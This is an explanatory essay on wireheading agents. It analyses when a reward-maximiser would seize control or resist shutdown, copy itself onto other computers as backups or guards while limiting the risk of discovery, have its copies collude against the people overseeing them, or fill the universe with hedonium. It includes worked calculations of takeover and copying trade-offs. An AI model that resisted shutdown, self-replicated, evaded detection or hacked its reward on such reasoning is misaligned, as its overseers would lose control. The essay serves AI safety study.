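Getting the energy may be dangerous, however. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can try to seize complete control of its surroundings. If it succeeds, its reward is completely safe and worth 100. If it fails, it loses everything. If the agent currently has a 0.01 risk per step of losing everything, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of failure is below about 50 per cent. If the current risk is only 0.001, the chance of failure has to be below 9 per cent. A wirehead that is left alone therefore has much less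 reason to attempt a takeover than one whose owner keeps trying to shut it down.

So the fortress argument holds only if the agent can take what it wants at little risk to itself. Cohen largely accepts this. His essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* is about AI capable enough to take over the world, and he says that doing so looks hard. He doesn't expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence except by helping to build something more advanced. He sees only a 5 per cent chance that his assumption about beating weaker opponents fails for at least one in a hundred of the extremely advanced agents he has in mind, and he describes that figure as biased towards optimism. The figure is his own judgement. Someone who thinks that even very capable agents would often lose could accept every other step and still reject the conclusion about energy.

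### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Some people argue instead that wireheading could make advanced AI safer. The AI researcher Joscha Bach's half-joking "Lebowski theorem" holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with anything harder than hacking its own reward function. If so, a system with an easily hacked reward will learn to hack it before becoming capable enough to be dangerous, and will then stop. Making the reward harder to hack could even be a mistake, since the first system to succeed would be more capable.

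A reward-maximiser has no built-in preference for avoiding effort. It takes the easy route to maximum reward because that route yields more reward or yields it sooner. If hard work would then keep the reward at its maximum for longer, the agent does the hard work.

Wireheading is also unlikely to last as a safety valve, because a system that stops doing useful work once it has hacked its reward is no use to its developers. They will probably switch it off, fix the weakness and try again, and they would do this for commercial reasons even if nobody working on safety encouraged them. Each fix makes hacking the reward take more skill, so a series of harmless wireheads could end in one that isn't harmless. It is therefore reasonable to worry about strengthening the defences, but developers are unlikely to leave them weak.

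Under some newer proposals, developers would deliberately satisfy some of an AI's desires. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests that if training teaches an AI to hack rewards, developers should steer it towards a benign form of reward-seeking that they can satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI things it wants that are easy to provide, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously.

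These proposals make cooperation a dependable source of reward, which lowers h without the agent having to do anything, so they don't rely on the agent being lazy. That ought to be enough for an agent that doesn't look far ahead. A patient agent that could seize control safely would still have to decide whether its developers' promise was as secure as the defences it could build itself.

### What if it doesn't care which plan it follows?

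An agent with a full reward might become indifferent, but that wouldn't guarantee that it stops. If every plan gives it 1 per step for ever, it has no reason to prefer either conquest or sitting still. Ring and Orseau's agent settles ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, and that action could be anything.

Exact ties between plans are also easily broken, because a perfect maximiser prefers any plan that makes its reward even very slightly safer. Real software may not detect such a small difference. If h is the risk of losing the reward, a program using ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − h to exactly 1 once h falls below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and an agent that estimates its future reward from experience will make far larger errors. This is a good reason to doubt that a real agent would guard against every comet. But an owner who is about to switch it off poses a risk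 large enough to show up in a rough estimate.

An agent that cares only about a capped reward would still compare its chances of getting that reward with and without a takeover. *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a superintelligence that treats any reward other than 1 as 0. Threats of punishment could work on it because an astronomical reward can't tempt it. It leaves its reward function alone as long as it is more likely to get its 1 that way than by taking over, so people would have to make takeover risky and good behaviour safe. The post ends with doubts that they could, since a superintelligence might finish its takeover in milliseconds and could probably fool an automatic detector easily.

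### Short-sighted and clumsy wireheads

Short horizons are a stronger objection, as the table shows. An agent with γ at 0.5 has almost no use for a fortress. Cohen and colleagues list short-sightedness among the possible ways of avoiding the problem, along with their concerns about it. (Whether designers can make useful agents this way is a separate matter.)

Even so, a short-sighted agent may defend itself against an immediate threat. If the chance of losing its reward rises to 90 per cent per step, its expected total falls from 2 to about 1.05. It would then defend itself if doing so worked at once and sacrificed less than about 0.95 of one step's reward. It has no reason to prepare for a threat a hundred steps away, but it may well react to someone about to unplug it.

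Some wireheads might be too clumsy to defend themselves. Eurisko, for example, just stopped. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't see the real world while they use the delusion box, so enjoying it conflicts with watching for danger. An agent that can rewrite its own program might even change its predictions so that it always expects to survive, which would be far less work than building real defences.

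A competent planner wouldn't make this last mistake, because it judges the change using its current predictions, and it currently predicts that believing itself safe won't stop anyone from switching it off. An agent might still damage itself by accident if it gains access to its own program before it understands what the program does. If it had already built a second program to keep its reward high, that program could go on defending the signal after the agent stopped working.

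Patience affects when an agent tampers as well as what it does afterwards. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step with no risk, while tampering earns 1 but may lead to the agent losing everything. An agent with γ at 0.5 does better by tampering even if the chance of losing everything is 66 per cent per step, but with γ at 0.99 that chance must be below about 0.7 per cent. The short-sighted agent therefore covers its sensor while its owner is watching and can remove the cover, whereas the patient one keeps cleaning the floor until it can tamper safely.

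*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes an extreme case in which the agent takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat to it before interfering with its reward. Impatient wireheads tamper where people can see them, so developers who had seen only those could easily conclude that wireheading was harmless.

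## Why might it copy its code onto other computers?

Suppose the kitchen robot, with its dirt sensor covered, can also reach other computers. It has at least three possible reasons to copy its program onto them, and they lead to very different amounts of copying. The copies could back up and protect the original's reward. The other computers could provide memory to store a larger reward. Or each copy could receive its own reward, which the agent adds to its total.

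The full argument that a wirehead would spread is a reconstruction. Different people have made parts of it, mostly while writing about something else, and none of the writers discussed here states all of it.

### Backups and guards

Omohundro suggested that an AI with almost any goal might keep copies of itself elsewhere as protection. If a wirehead did this, a fault or an angry owner in one place would no longer end the reward. A copy could keep receiving reward in the original's place, or repair the original and put the cover back on the sensor.

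An agent might also send out copies of itself before it controls its reward. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that gets reward whenever a person presses a button on a wall. The AI comes to want those presses much as an addict wants a drug, and it does useful work in exchange for them. Byrnes thinks this arrangement lasts only until the AI finds a way around it, such as sending a copy of itself onto the internet, where it can reproduce and gather enough power to brainwash whoever controls the button. He doubts that hiding the button would help, and would still expect the AI to want a copy of itself to escape. This is a forecast about a type of AI that nobody has built yet, so no experiment has tested it.

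*Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) studies a much more benign form of backup copying, in which an agent makes identical copies of itself to get a single job done. Copying helps when the environment is noisy and one copy might fail, and the paper's algorithm weighs the benefit of each extra copy against its drawbacks. A wirehead with something to hide would also have to consider that each extra copy is one more thing for people to find.

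Suppose each machine that holds a copy fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Suppose also that each copy after the first adds a 2 per cent chance that people find all the copies and shut them down. If the agent needs only one survivor, its chance of success with n copies is

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

That comes to 0.900 with one copy, 0.970 with two and 0.959 with three, so two is best. The second copy cuts the risk that every machine fails from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A third can remove at most the remaining 1 per cent but adds another 2 per cent risk of discovery. Even if the risk of discovery were only one in a million per copy, the best number would be six.

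The example probably overstates the benefit of backups, since copies of one program tend to share its faults. If half of the 10 per cent risk comes from something that would stop every copy at once, two copies raise the chance of success only to 0.928. The benefit also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Suppose it faces the original odds at every step and replaces any machine it loses. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total reward is about 9 with one copy, 25 with two and 20 with three. With a discount factor of 0.5, the second copy raises the total only from 1.8 to 1.9, so almost any drawback to making that copy would deter the agent.

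An agent that wants backups has a reason to copy itself a few times, but it would need some other reason to copy itself onto every computer it could reach.

### Memory for a larger number

Omohundro's chess robot wants the register that counts its wins to hold the largest possible number, so it could use any amount of memory. Some online discussions of AI safety extend this idea to a superintelligence that turns the universe into hardware for storing one enormous number. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the broader term *infrastructure profusion* for an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, covers this failure alongside wireheading.

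A gigabyte of memory can hold a number with about 2.4 billion digits, and a second gigabyte makes room for the square of that number. Each added gigabyte therefore raises the largest number the agent can store by more than the one before, whereas the benefit of extra backups shrinks quickly.

This makes the agent reckless. If it simply maximises its expected reward, it will risk everything for one extra bit whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, because success doubles its reward. For ten extra bits, which multiply the reward by 1,024, it will accept a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. A risk of discovery that would limit the backup-seeking agent to two copies would hardly deter this one.

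Unbounded rewards can also make it impossible for the agent to rank its plans by their total reward. Suppose it could add a bit at every step for ever, so that its reward kept doubling. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step would add 1.98 times as much to the total as the step before, so the total would be infinite, as it would be for many other plans. Ring and Orseau avoid this problem by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, so their results don't cover an agent of this kind. Real hardware is limited, so the total stays finite, but the agent would still risk almost anything to increase it.

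An agent reasons like this only if its reward has no upper limit and it regards a longer number as more of the same reward. An ordinary 64-bit counter usually goes back to zero when it passes its limit. To count higher, the agent would have to rewrite the program that reads the counter, and it would do that only if it already wanted the larger numbers the new program could read.

A better way of writing numbers could also save the agent a lot of hardware. A program that reads "9^9^9" as nine to the power of nine to the ninth stores a number with 370 million digits in five characters. But in any notation, a fixed amount of memory limits how large a number the agent can write, so more memory would eventually help.

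An agent that wants other computers to store digits of its reward doesn't need to run on them. The agent's owner might find a small storage program on thousands of machines and the agent itself on only one.

### Copies that earn their own reward

Now suppose that every copy receives its own reward and the agent counts all of it. With the same odds as before, each copy has a 0.9 chance of escaping machine failure, and all of them depend on nobody discovering the operation. If each surviving copy earns 1, the expected total is

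0.9n × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

The expected total reward peaks at about 16.7, with 49 or 50 copies. The agent accepts a 62 or 63 per cent chance that people will find all the copies and shut them down, because so many copies get their reward if that doesn't happen.

The best number of copies is roughly one divided by the risk of discovery per copy, so a risk of 0.1 per cent gives about 1,000 and a risk of one in a million gives about a million. The best number grows without limit as the risk falls towards zero. The agent would also have reason to strip each copy down to what it needs to receive reward, so that more copies fit on each machine.

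An agent spreads to every computer if it adds up the rewards of all its copies and the risk of discovery is very small. Even an agent that needed only one surviving copy would always gain a little from making another if copying carried no risk and used no resources. But its tenth copy would reduce its chance of losing every copy by less than one in a billion, so almost any risk or use of resources would outweigh the benefit.

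Adding up the copies' rewards assumes that the agent counts those rewards as its own, which an agent that cares only about itself may have no reason to do.

### Whose reward is it?

Laurent Orseau, who worked on the delusion box with Mark Ring, took up this question in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). He starts from the usual theory, which has only one agent, whose future reward is whatever it receives later. Once the agent can be copied, it is unclear which later rewards belong to it.

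Orseau's *multi-slot framework* puts agents in numbered slots, which stand for computers or robot bodies. At each step, every agent acts. The environment then copies some agents into other slots, deletes others, and sends an observation, including a reward, to each occupied slot. Agents can trigger copying through their actions. They don't know which slot they are in unless their observations reveal it.

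There are many ways to define such an agent's future. It could count only the reward that arrives in its present slot, or all the reward its copies receive, or the reward of its unluckiest copy, or that of every agent descended from the same ancestor. Orseau works out three definitions in detail:

- A *copy-centred* agent counts the rewards of all its copies, with equal weights that add up to 1.
- A *static slot-centred* agent counts only the reward that arrives in one fixed slot. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account that the agent wants to fill while ignoring every other account.
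- A *dynamic slot-centred* agent counts only the reward that arrives in the slot it thinks it occupies now.

The copy-centred agent averages its copies' rewards, whereas the agent with 50 copies added them up. Orseau used an average because the sum can be infinite. For example, if the number of copies doubles at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the combined weight of later rewards grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. He calls equal weighting an arbitrary choice. A real agent could occupy only a finite number of computers, so its total would be finite even if it gave every copy a full weight of 1.

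Whether the agent spreads depends on this choice. An agent that averages reward across its copies values ten copies with a reward of 1 each the same as one such copy. In the worked example, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, which falls with every extra copy.

| What the agent counts | Best number at 2% risk per extra copy | At 0.1% | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of its copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
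| Whether at least one copy survives | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total reward of its copies | 49 or 50 | 999 or 1,000 | 999,999 or 1,000,000 |

An agent that averages reward across its copies gains nothing from a running backup. Each of two copies carries half the weight and has a 0.9 chance of surviving, so the expected reward is still 0.9. A stored copy that starts only after the original fails is more useful, because only one agent runs at a time and it carries the full weight.

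The slides for Orseau's conference talk, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014), offer two interpretations of the copy-centred agent. It may care about all its copies equally, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. On the second interpretation, an agent with a thousand copies expects to become only one of them, so it makes sense for it to average their rewards.

### Would it teleport for a reward?

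Orseau tested his definitions in thought experiments about teleportation. The results are proofs about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, so they show what each definition implies but not which one a real machine would follow.

In the simpler experiment, an agent can stay in its slot for a reward of R′ or move to another slot, leaving nothing behind, for a reward of R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The slot-centred agents stay whenever R′ is above zero, however large R is, because they place no value on a reward in another slot.

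The other experiment leaves the original in place for a while. If the agent chooses to teleport, its copy in the new slot gets R, while the original gets 0 and disappears at the next step. Suppose a copy-centred agent teleports at every opportunity, and call its expected total V. Half the weight goes to the new copy, which gets R now and faces the same choice at the next step. The other half goes to the doomed original, which gets nothing. So

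V = ½(R + γV)

which gives V = R/(2 − γ). Staying put for ever gives R′/(1 − γ). Teleporting is therefore better only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

R has to be more than 11 times R′ with a discount factor of 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ with a discount factor of 0.99. A more patient agent needs a larger R because it also counts the later teleportations, each of which halves the weight of everything that follows. If rewards can't exceed 1 and the agent already gets 0.6 where it is, no possible reward would be high enough.

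Ordinary AIXI, which has no concept of slots or copies, can learn to pick whichever option gives more reward. It never expects to be the copy that disappears, because it only reasons from the memories of a survivor. An agent like this might make copies carelessly, and its good record so far would contain no evidence about the copies that didn't survive.

Orseau also considers a static slot-centred agent that has to learn how its environment works. It knows that it is in some version of the second experiment, but not which choice keeps it in the slot it cares about. When Orseau sets R equal to R′ and forces the agent to follow a fixed policy for long enough, the agent then keeps to that policy for ever, whether the policy is to always teleport or never to teleport. It assumes that it has been in the right slot all along and that changing its policy could take it out of that slot.

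Orseau gives a human version of this in his talk. Every night, a machine duplicates you in your sleep. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other dies painlessly in a red room. After a thousand nights, you remember only blue rooms. You are then offered money to go through another night. If you feel safe because you have woken up every time so far, you are reasoning as AIXI does.

These results suggest that a machine's history might affect whether it treats a copy as itself. If operators had moved a program between servers throughout its training, the program might treat another move as routine. This is speculation, because Orseau's proof is about an ideal agent choosing between equal rewards.

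An earlier paper, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), raises the same problem without slots. It describes an agent that is just a pattern of cells in a grid whose rules do all the computing. One possible goal is to preserve a particular pattern, which they call the agent's "heart", and this gives the agent something to defend. Another is to maximise the number of live cells in the entire grid, which gives the agent a reason to fill all the available space. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is "the agent". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* praises the model for seeming to capture all the problems of an agent that is part of its world, but expresses doubt that it is useful, because it assumes so little.

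### Would the copies cooperate?

Copies are useful as backups and guards only if they work for the original agent. Copies of a static slot-centred agent might, because they would all value reward in the same slot, wherever they ran. For example, a copy of the robot's program on the laptop would want the robot in the kitchen to keep its perfect score.

Copies of a dynamic slot-centred agent are less reliable. Just after copying, two of them may have identical memories and not know which slot they are in, so each has to plan for both slots. Once one sees something that reveals its slot, it stops caring about the other. The copy on the laptop then wants the laptop's electricity and memory for its own reward, and may see the original as a competitor.

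The copies would still have some interests in common. If finding one would lead people to the rest, no copy would want another to attract attention. Byrnes makes a similar point about a plan in which two AIs debate and people press the reward button for the more convincing one. He expects the AIs to work together against the people running the debate, since both would gain from controlling the buttons. The two AIs might come into conflict once they had control.

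Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, studied decisions by agents that don't know which of several possible agents they are. He found that their choices depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. Even two identical agents have different goals if each cares about "my reward" and they are in different places, just as two people who each want to win the same race have different goals.

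Orseau's framework can't predict what such rivals would do, because he excluded interaction between copies. An agent that plans around its copy must model something as complicated as itself, and the copy must model the agent in turn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines whether agents can include agents like themselves among the possibilities they consider. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes an earlier solution, a version of AIXI that consults a "reflective" oracle, but this solution still assumes unlimited computing power.

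Existing AI systems make it even harder to say who the rivals would be. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a paper on legal liability, that what looks like a single AI agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives the example of a debate between AIs. The debaters and the judge could count as one AI because they started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or as different AIs because training rewards them for different things. The difference in rewards probably matters more to whether they would be rivals.

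*The Artificial Self* reports that language models generally prefer coherent identities, but different models lean towards different ones. It also argues that an AI faces a different strategic situation from a human with the same goals, because people can copy, edit or simulate it without its knowledge. An original might therefore have reason to worry about what people do to its copies, since anyone who captured one could run it repeatedly to find out how the original would respond to a threat.

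In the worked example, a second copy raised the chance of keeping the reward from 0.900 to 0.970. Suppose this copy is meant to restore the original after a failure, but might instead take over the hardware and leave the original with nothing. Copying is then worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is below about 7 per cent. A wirehead that understood its own motives might well put the chance higher, because the copy would share those motives.

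### Guards with no goals of their own

A safer option is for the robot to install a small program that doesn't seek reward and so can't compete for it. The program could check whether the sensor cover is in place, restart the machine after a power cut and restore any file that someone has changed. It takes up little memory and may be harder to find than a full copy. Byrnes suggests that an AI with control of its reward button might build a robot to press it, or build more buttons that all feed reward back to itself, neither of which requires a second agent.

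Simple guards can't cope with much that the agent didn't foresee. A restart program helps after a power cut, but not when an investigator unplugs the machine and takes it away. To deal with people, a guard has to plan, and to plan it needs some kind of goal. The wirehead then has much the same problem as its designers had, which is to build a capable agent that shares its builder's goals. This may be easier for the wirehead than it was for them, since "keep the number on that machine high" is a much simpler goal than "make humans happy".

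A self-regarding reward-maximiser that understood all this would probably prefer a few backups and a larger number of simple guards to thousands of copies of itself. It might still want influence over many computers, but it could get that without running its own code on each one.

### What it would want after taking control

All of this assumes that the agent has a definite goal and that the goal stays the same once it has power. Byrnes doubts that anyone could predict what his button-seeking AI would do at that point. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or use a robot instead. He thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all of humanity to protect the button, if it could. But he is much surer that its goals would conflict with human power than he is about what they would be.

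His uncertainty comes from how he expects such an AI to learn. It chooses plans using a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be, and after carrying out a plan, it corrects the estimate to fit the reward it received. It will have corrected the estimate many times in familiar situations, but seizing power would be new to it, so its estimate there would be untested. Some actions, such as rewriting its own program, also can't be undone. The AI may deliberately avoid others, as people avoid addictive drugs, and so never learn how much reward they would bring.

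In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader objects that the AI might come to want something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes replies with the case of an AI that also wants other red buttons pressed. When it saw people press them and got no reward, it would have a chance to correct itself.

An AI that has never copied itself may wrongly expect a copy's reward to feel like its own. When its first copy starts running, the original gets no extra reward and learns that copying didn't benefit it. By then, the copy is on another computer and has its own reward to protect.

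## What would an agent do that values bliss wherever it occurs?

An impersonal bliss-maximiser wants pleasurable experience to exist wherever it can, so unlike a self-regarding agent, it values the reward its copies receive. A blissful program on the other side of the world serves this goal as well as one in the same room, and every computer without such a program is a missed opportunity. The agent would therefore want to spread these programs to every computer as an end in itself.

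A reward-maximiser had reason to make large numbers of copies only if it counted their rewards as its own. An impersonal bliss-maximiser adds up everyone's pleasure anyway, so it has the same reason to spread without having to decide which copies are "it". (An agent that cared about *average* pleasure would behave differently. One ecstatic mind would be enough for it, and it might want to get rid of everyone less happy.)

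The agent's copies would also have little reason to fight. If one took over the original's hardware and produced more bliss with it, that would serve the original's goal.

The programs that spread need not feel anything themselves. *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition* describes hypothetical robots that have no feelings but want as many positive human experiences as possible, and turn the universe into computers to run those experiences. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, the philosopher David Pearce gives a reason to separate planning from feeling bliss. He doubts that a constantly stimulated brain could be intelligent, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. A captured computer might therefore be running either an unfeeling planner or a blissful program that does nothing.

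The planners might run for a long time before any blissful program does. Suppose a computer can spend a day either running a blissful program or capturing one more computer. An agent that starts with one computer and runs the blissful program from the start gets ten computer-days of bliss in ten days. If it spends the first nine days spreading, it has 512 computers on the tenth day and gets 512 computer-days of bliss. Until then it produces no bliss and looks like any other program that captures computers. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 per day would start on the bliss immediately, but Pearce argues that a strict utilitarian can't discount the future at any noticeable rate.

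### Hedonium

The word "hedonium", from Carl Shulman's essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), means computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. "Dolorium" is the equivalent for pain. Shulman was writing about utilitarians who want to maximise total pleasure minus pain. The Sun gives out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and animals' nervous systems use only part of the energy that life uses. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's resources on hedonium or dolorium, what humans and animals feel on Earth would hardly affect the total.

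Shulman's default guess is that hedonium and dolorium would be equally efficient. In animals, the worst pains may well be more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating. This reason doesn't apply to hardware built only to feel pleasure, since it has no offspring to lose.

One commenter on the essay doubted that there would be much hedonium or dolorium, because evolution favours things that reproduce over things that sit in bliss. The commenter also pointed out that rivals could blackmail anyone who wanted hedonium by threatening to make dolorium. An impersonal bliss-maximiser that also counts pain would have to take that threat seriously, whereas a self-regarding agent could ignore pain on someone else's computer.

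People sometimes use "utilitronium" to mean the same as hedonium. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* notes that the word can also mean matter optimised for whatever is ultimately valuable, such as satisfied preferences. Pearce describes a "utilitronium shockwave", in which self-copying spacecraft spread utilitronium at close to the speed of light, first across our galaxy and then across the surrounding clusters of galaxies. According to current physics, the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually stop the shockwave.

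Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might go about this. It first makes *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Then it looks for savings:

- It leaves out memory, perception, language and planning, and might keep only the circuitry for reward.
- It simulates that circuitry more coarsely, without the finer workings of the neurons.
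- It replaces calculations that come up often with a lookup table, which is a stored list of answers.
- It lets many minds share most of the same computing machinery.

Each saving in computation makes room for more minds, but it adds pleasure only if the simplified minds still feel it. A lookup table might give all the right answers without anyone feeling anything. If a thousand minds share nearly all their machinery, it is unclear whether there are a thousand pleasures or only one. Bostrom's AI makes these cuts "according to its definition of pleasure", so a mistake in the definition would affect everything it builds.

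### A few ecstasies or many mild pleasures?

Hedonium may not be as ecstatic as it sounds. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers what happens if the cost of an experience is convex, meaning that each further step in intensity costs more than the one before. Robots trying to create the largest total of pleasure would then not perfect each planet before moving on. They would produce a mix of mediocre experiences. (The title presumably alludes to Derek Parfit's example of an enormous population whose lives of Muzak and potatoes are barely worth living.)

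Suppose the agent has 10,000 units of energy, and producing a pleasure of intensity *x* takes *x*² units. Keeping a mind running may also use some energy, no matter how little pleasure it feels. The table shows the total pleasure, which is the number of whole minds the agent can power times the intensity of each mind's pleasure.

| Intensity of each pleasure | Total with no running cost | Total with a running cost of 1 | Total with a running cost of 25 |
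|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 800 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,920 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 384 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 990 | 40 |

With no running cost, milder is always better, and the agent ends up with an immense number of barely pleasant experiences. With a running cost of *f*, the total is about

10,000*x*/(*f* + *x*²)

which is largest when *x*² equals *f*. The agent should then spend as much on each mind's pleasure as on keeping it running. The best intensity is 1 when the running cost is 1, and 5 when it is 25.

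This implies, oddly, that Bostrom's AI should make each mind less ecstatic as it gets better at stripping minds down. A mind without memory and language takes fewer resources to run. If removing them cuts those resources from 25 units to 1, the highest possible total bliss rises from 1,000 to 5,000, but the intensity per mind that produces it falls from 5 to 1.

Trammell adds that robots with limited time would generally aim for more intense bliss, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. In the example, suppose running a mind has no energy overhead, but the agent can find room for only 100 minds before its time runs out. It should use 100 units of energy on each, for an intensity of 10 and a total of 1,000. At an intensity of 1, the same 100 minds would total only 100 and leave most of the energy unused.

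Nobody knows whether each increase in the intensity of pleasure takes more resources than the last. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, whatever its intensity. He considers it an open question whether hardware would produce more pleasure through one intense experience or many milder ones. If each increase in intensity took fewer resources than the last, the agent would build a few ecstatic minds.

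Making bliss more intense might not even take more computing power. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) discusses Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which someone breeds "yayflies", insects engineered to spend their few hours of adult life in intense joy. Another character suggests modelling one on a computer and changing a single variable, so that its pleasure is a trillion trillion trillion trillion times as intense. If that worked, one computer would be enough, and the agent would have little reason to spread except to protect that computer or find memory for an even larger number.

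### Does a reward counter feel anything?

Changing a reward variable wouldn't obviously change any pleasure. If you multiply all of an agent's rewards by a trillion, it still prefers the same plans. If the agent can't die, shifting its rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 doesn't change its preferences either. If the number itself were pleasure, an agent on the first scale would often feel good, while an otherwise identical agent on the second would never feel better than neutral.

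The kitchen robot's score matters because the rest of the robot uses it. If only the counter were left, set to its maximum, it would be some memory cells holding a pattern. The same pattern could record the number of tins in a warehouse, and it is hard to see why it would be pleasant in one case and not in the other.

Philosophical accounts of pleasure generally require more than a number. Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary, so pleasure requires an experience. Other philosophers hold that a sensation is pleasant if the one having it wants to have it, which requires both a sensation and someone to want it. Both accounts leave open whether a complex program could feel pleasure, but a counter alone seems to meet neither requirement.

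A reward circuit copied from a brain is a harder case. Olds's rats relentlessly pressed a pedal for a current that may have made them want more without giving them any pleasure. An AI that defined pleasure as whatever keeps an animal pressing the pedal might fill the world with craving. By contrast, some Epicurean views treat the complete absence of pain as the limit of pleasure, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering. An agent with that definition would have no greater bliss to seek once pain was gone, and might be satisfied with a world in which nobody existed to feel pain.

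Even a detailed simulation of a happy person might not be happy. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that a process lacks something if its symbols don't refer to real objects. Repeatedly copying a description of a happy state might therefore create no extra happiness. This worry is serious for simulated joy at the recovery of a friend who doesn't exist. It seems weaker for raw bodily pleasure because, as Pearce points out, orgasmic bliss isn't *about* anything.

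The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* measures "functional wellbeing" in existing language models in several independent ways, and finds that the measures agree more closely in larger models. It also finds a zero point separating good experiences from bad, and that models try to end the bad ones when they can. An ordinary reward scale has no such zero point, so functional wellbeing is more than a count of reward. But the paper doesn't claim that the models are conscious, and the Center's *CAIS Research Roundup* calls subjective experience in current systems an open question. An agent told to maximise functional wellbeing could produce enormous amounts of it without anyone learning whether any of it was felt.

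Knutsson describes a similar problem with units of pleasure. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. A machine might produce very many noticeable differences and still not seem to feel more pleasure than a human. Some people would see this as cheating. An agent can therefore start with a reasonable scientific measure and still maximise the wrong thing.

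An agent whose final goal is activity in a particular circuit would have no reason to stop if it found evidence that the circuit feels nothing. Hedonists would consider the result worthless, because they value pleasure for how it feels. This would be reward hacking on a cosmic scale, with the agent exploiting a flawed definition of pleasure instead of a flawed scoring rule.

An agent whose goal was real pleasure, whatever that turned out to be, would have a strong reason to investigate before it built anything. If it didn't discount the future and expected its hedonium to last for billions of years, a thousand years of research would cost it very little. But it wouldn't need to be sure in the end. Schwitzgebel supposes that there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that yayflies feel anything and that, if they do, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. He also supposes that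 the resources needed to keep one person alive could produce 100 million yayflies a day. Over a human life, rounded up to 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand. An agent that maximised expected pleasure would therefore replace people with insects, even if it was 99.9 per cent sure that the insects felt nothing, unless it could build something with more expected pleasure. Schwitzgebel invites anyone who thinks this choice is wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism might be mistaken.

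### Would a universe of hedonium be good?

If the definition is right and hedonium does feel wonderful, the classical hedonistic utilitarian case for making it is simple. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, and hardly anything else could produce so much pleasure.

Pearce says the prospect appeals to almost no one, and he thinks one reason is that people expect to lose themselves in it. Yet few people complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they forget who they are during it. Defenders of hedonium can add that people judge it from the outside. Variety, company and achievement usually go with happiness, so a world without them looks bleak even if everyone in it feels better than any human ever has.

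If utilitarianism is right, quadrillions of happy insects seem preferable to billions of happy people, a related result that the philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the "rebugnant conclusion". Schwitzgebel describes him as ambivalent about it, though Sebo does say that morality will become stranger as we accept how large and varied the moral community is. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) take seriously the possibility that digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. These arguments are a good answer to someone who objects only that hedonium is strange, but they don't show that pleasure is the only thing worth having.

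The most obvious objection is that making hedonium would probably kill everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) quotes Bostrom's reasoning that simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so an AI that wanted the most pleasure would have no use for them. Friendship, knowledge and people's plans for their own lives would also disappear. Someone who cares about happy *lives* may see little value in a repeating moment of delight with no past, no future and nobody else in it.

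Another objection is that hedonium is all the same. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a world of many different excellent lives with a world of the same size that contains only copies of the best of them. He finds the varied world better, but most standard theories imply the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the best-off person would surely improve it. The improved world would have exactly the same levels of wellbeing as the world of copies. If only those levels matter, the two are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original varied world.

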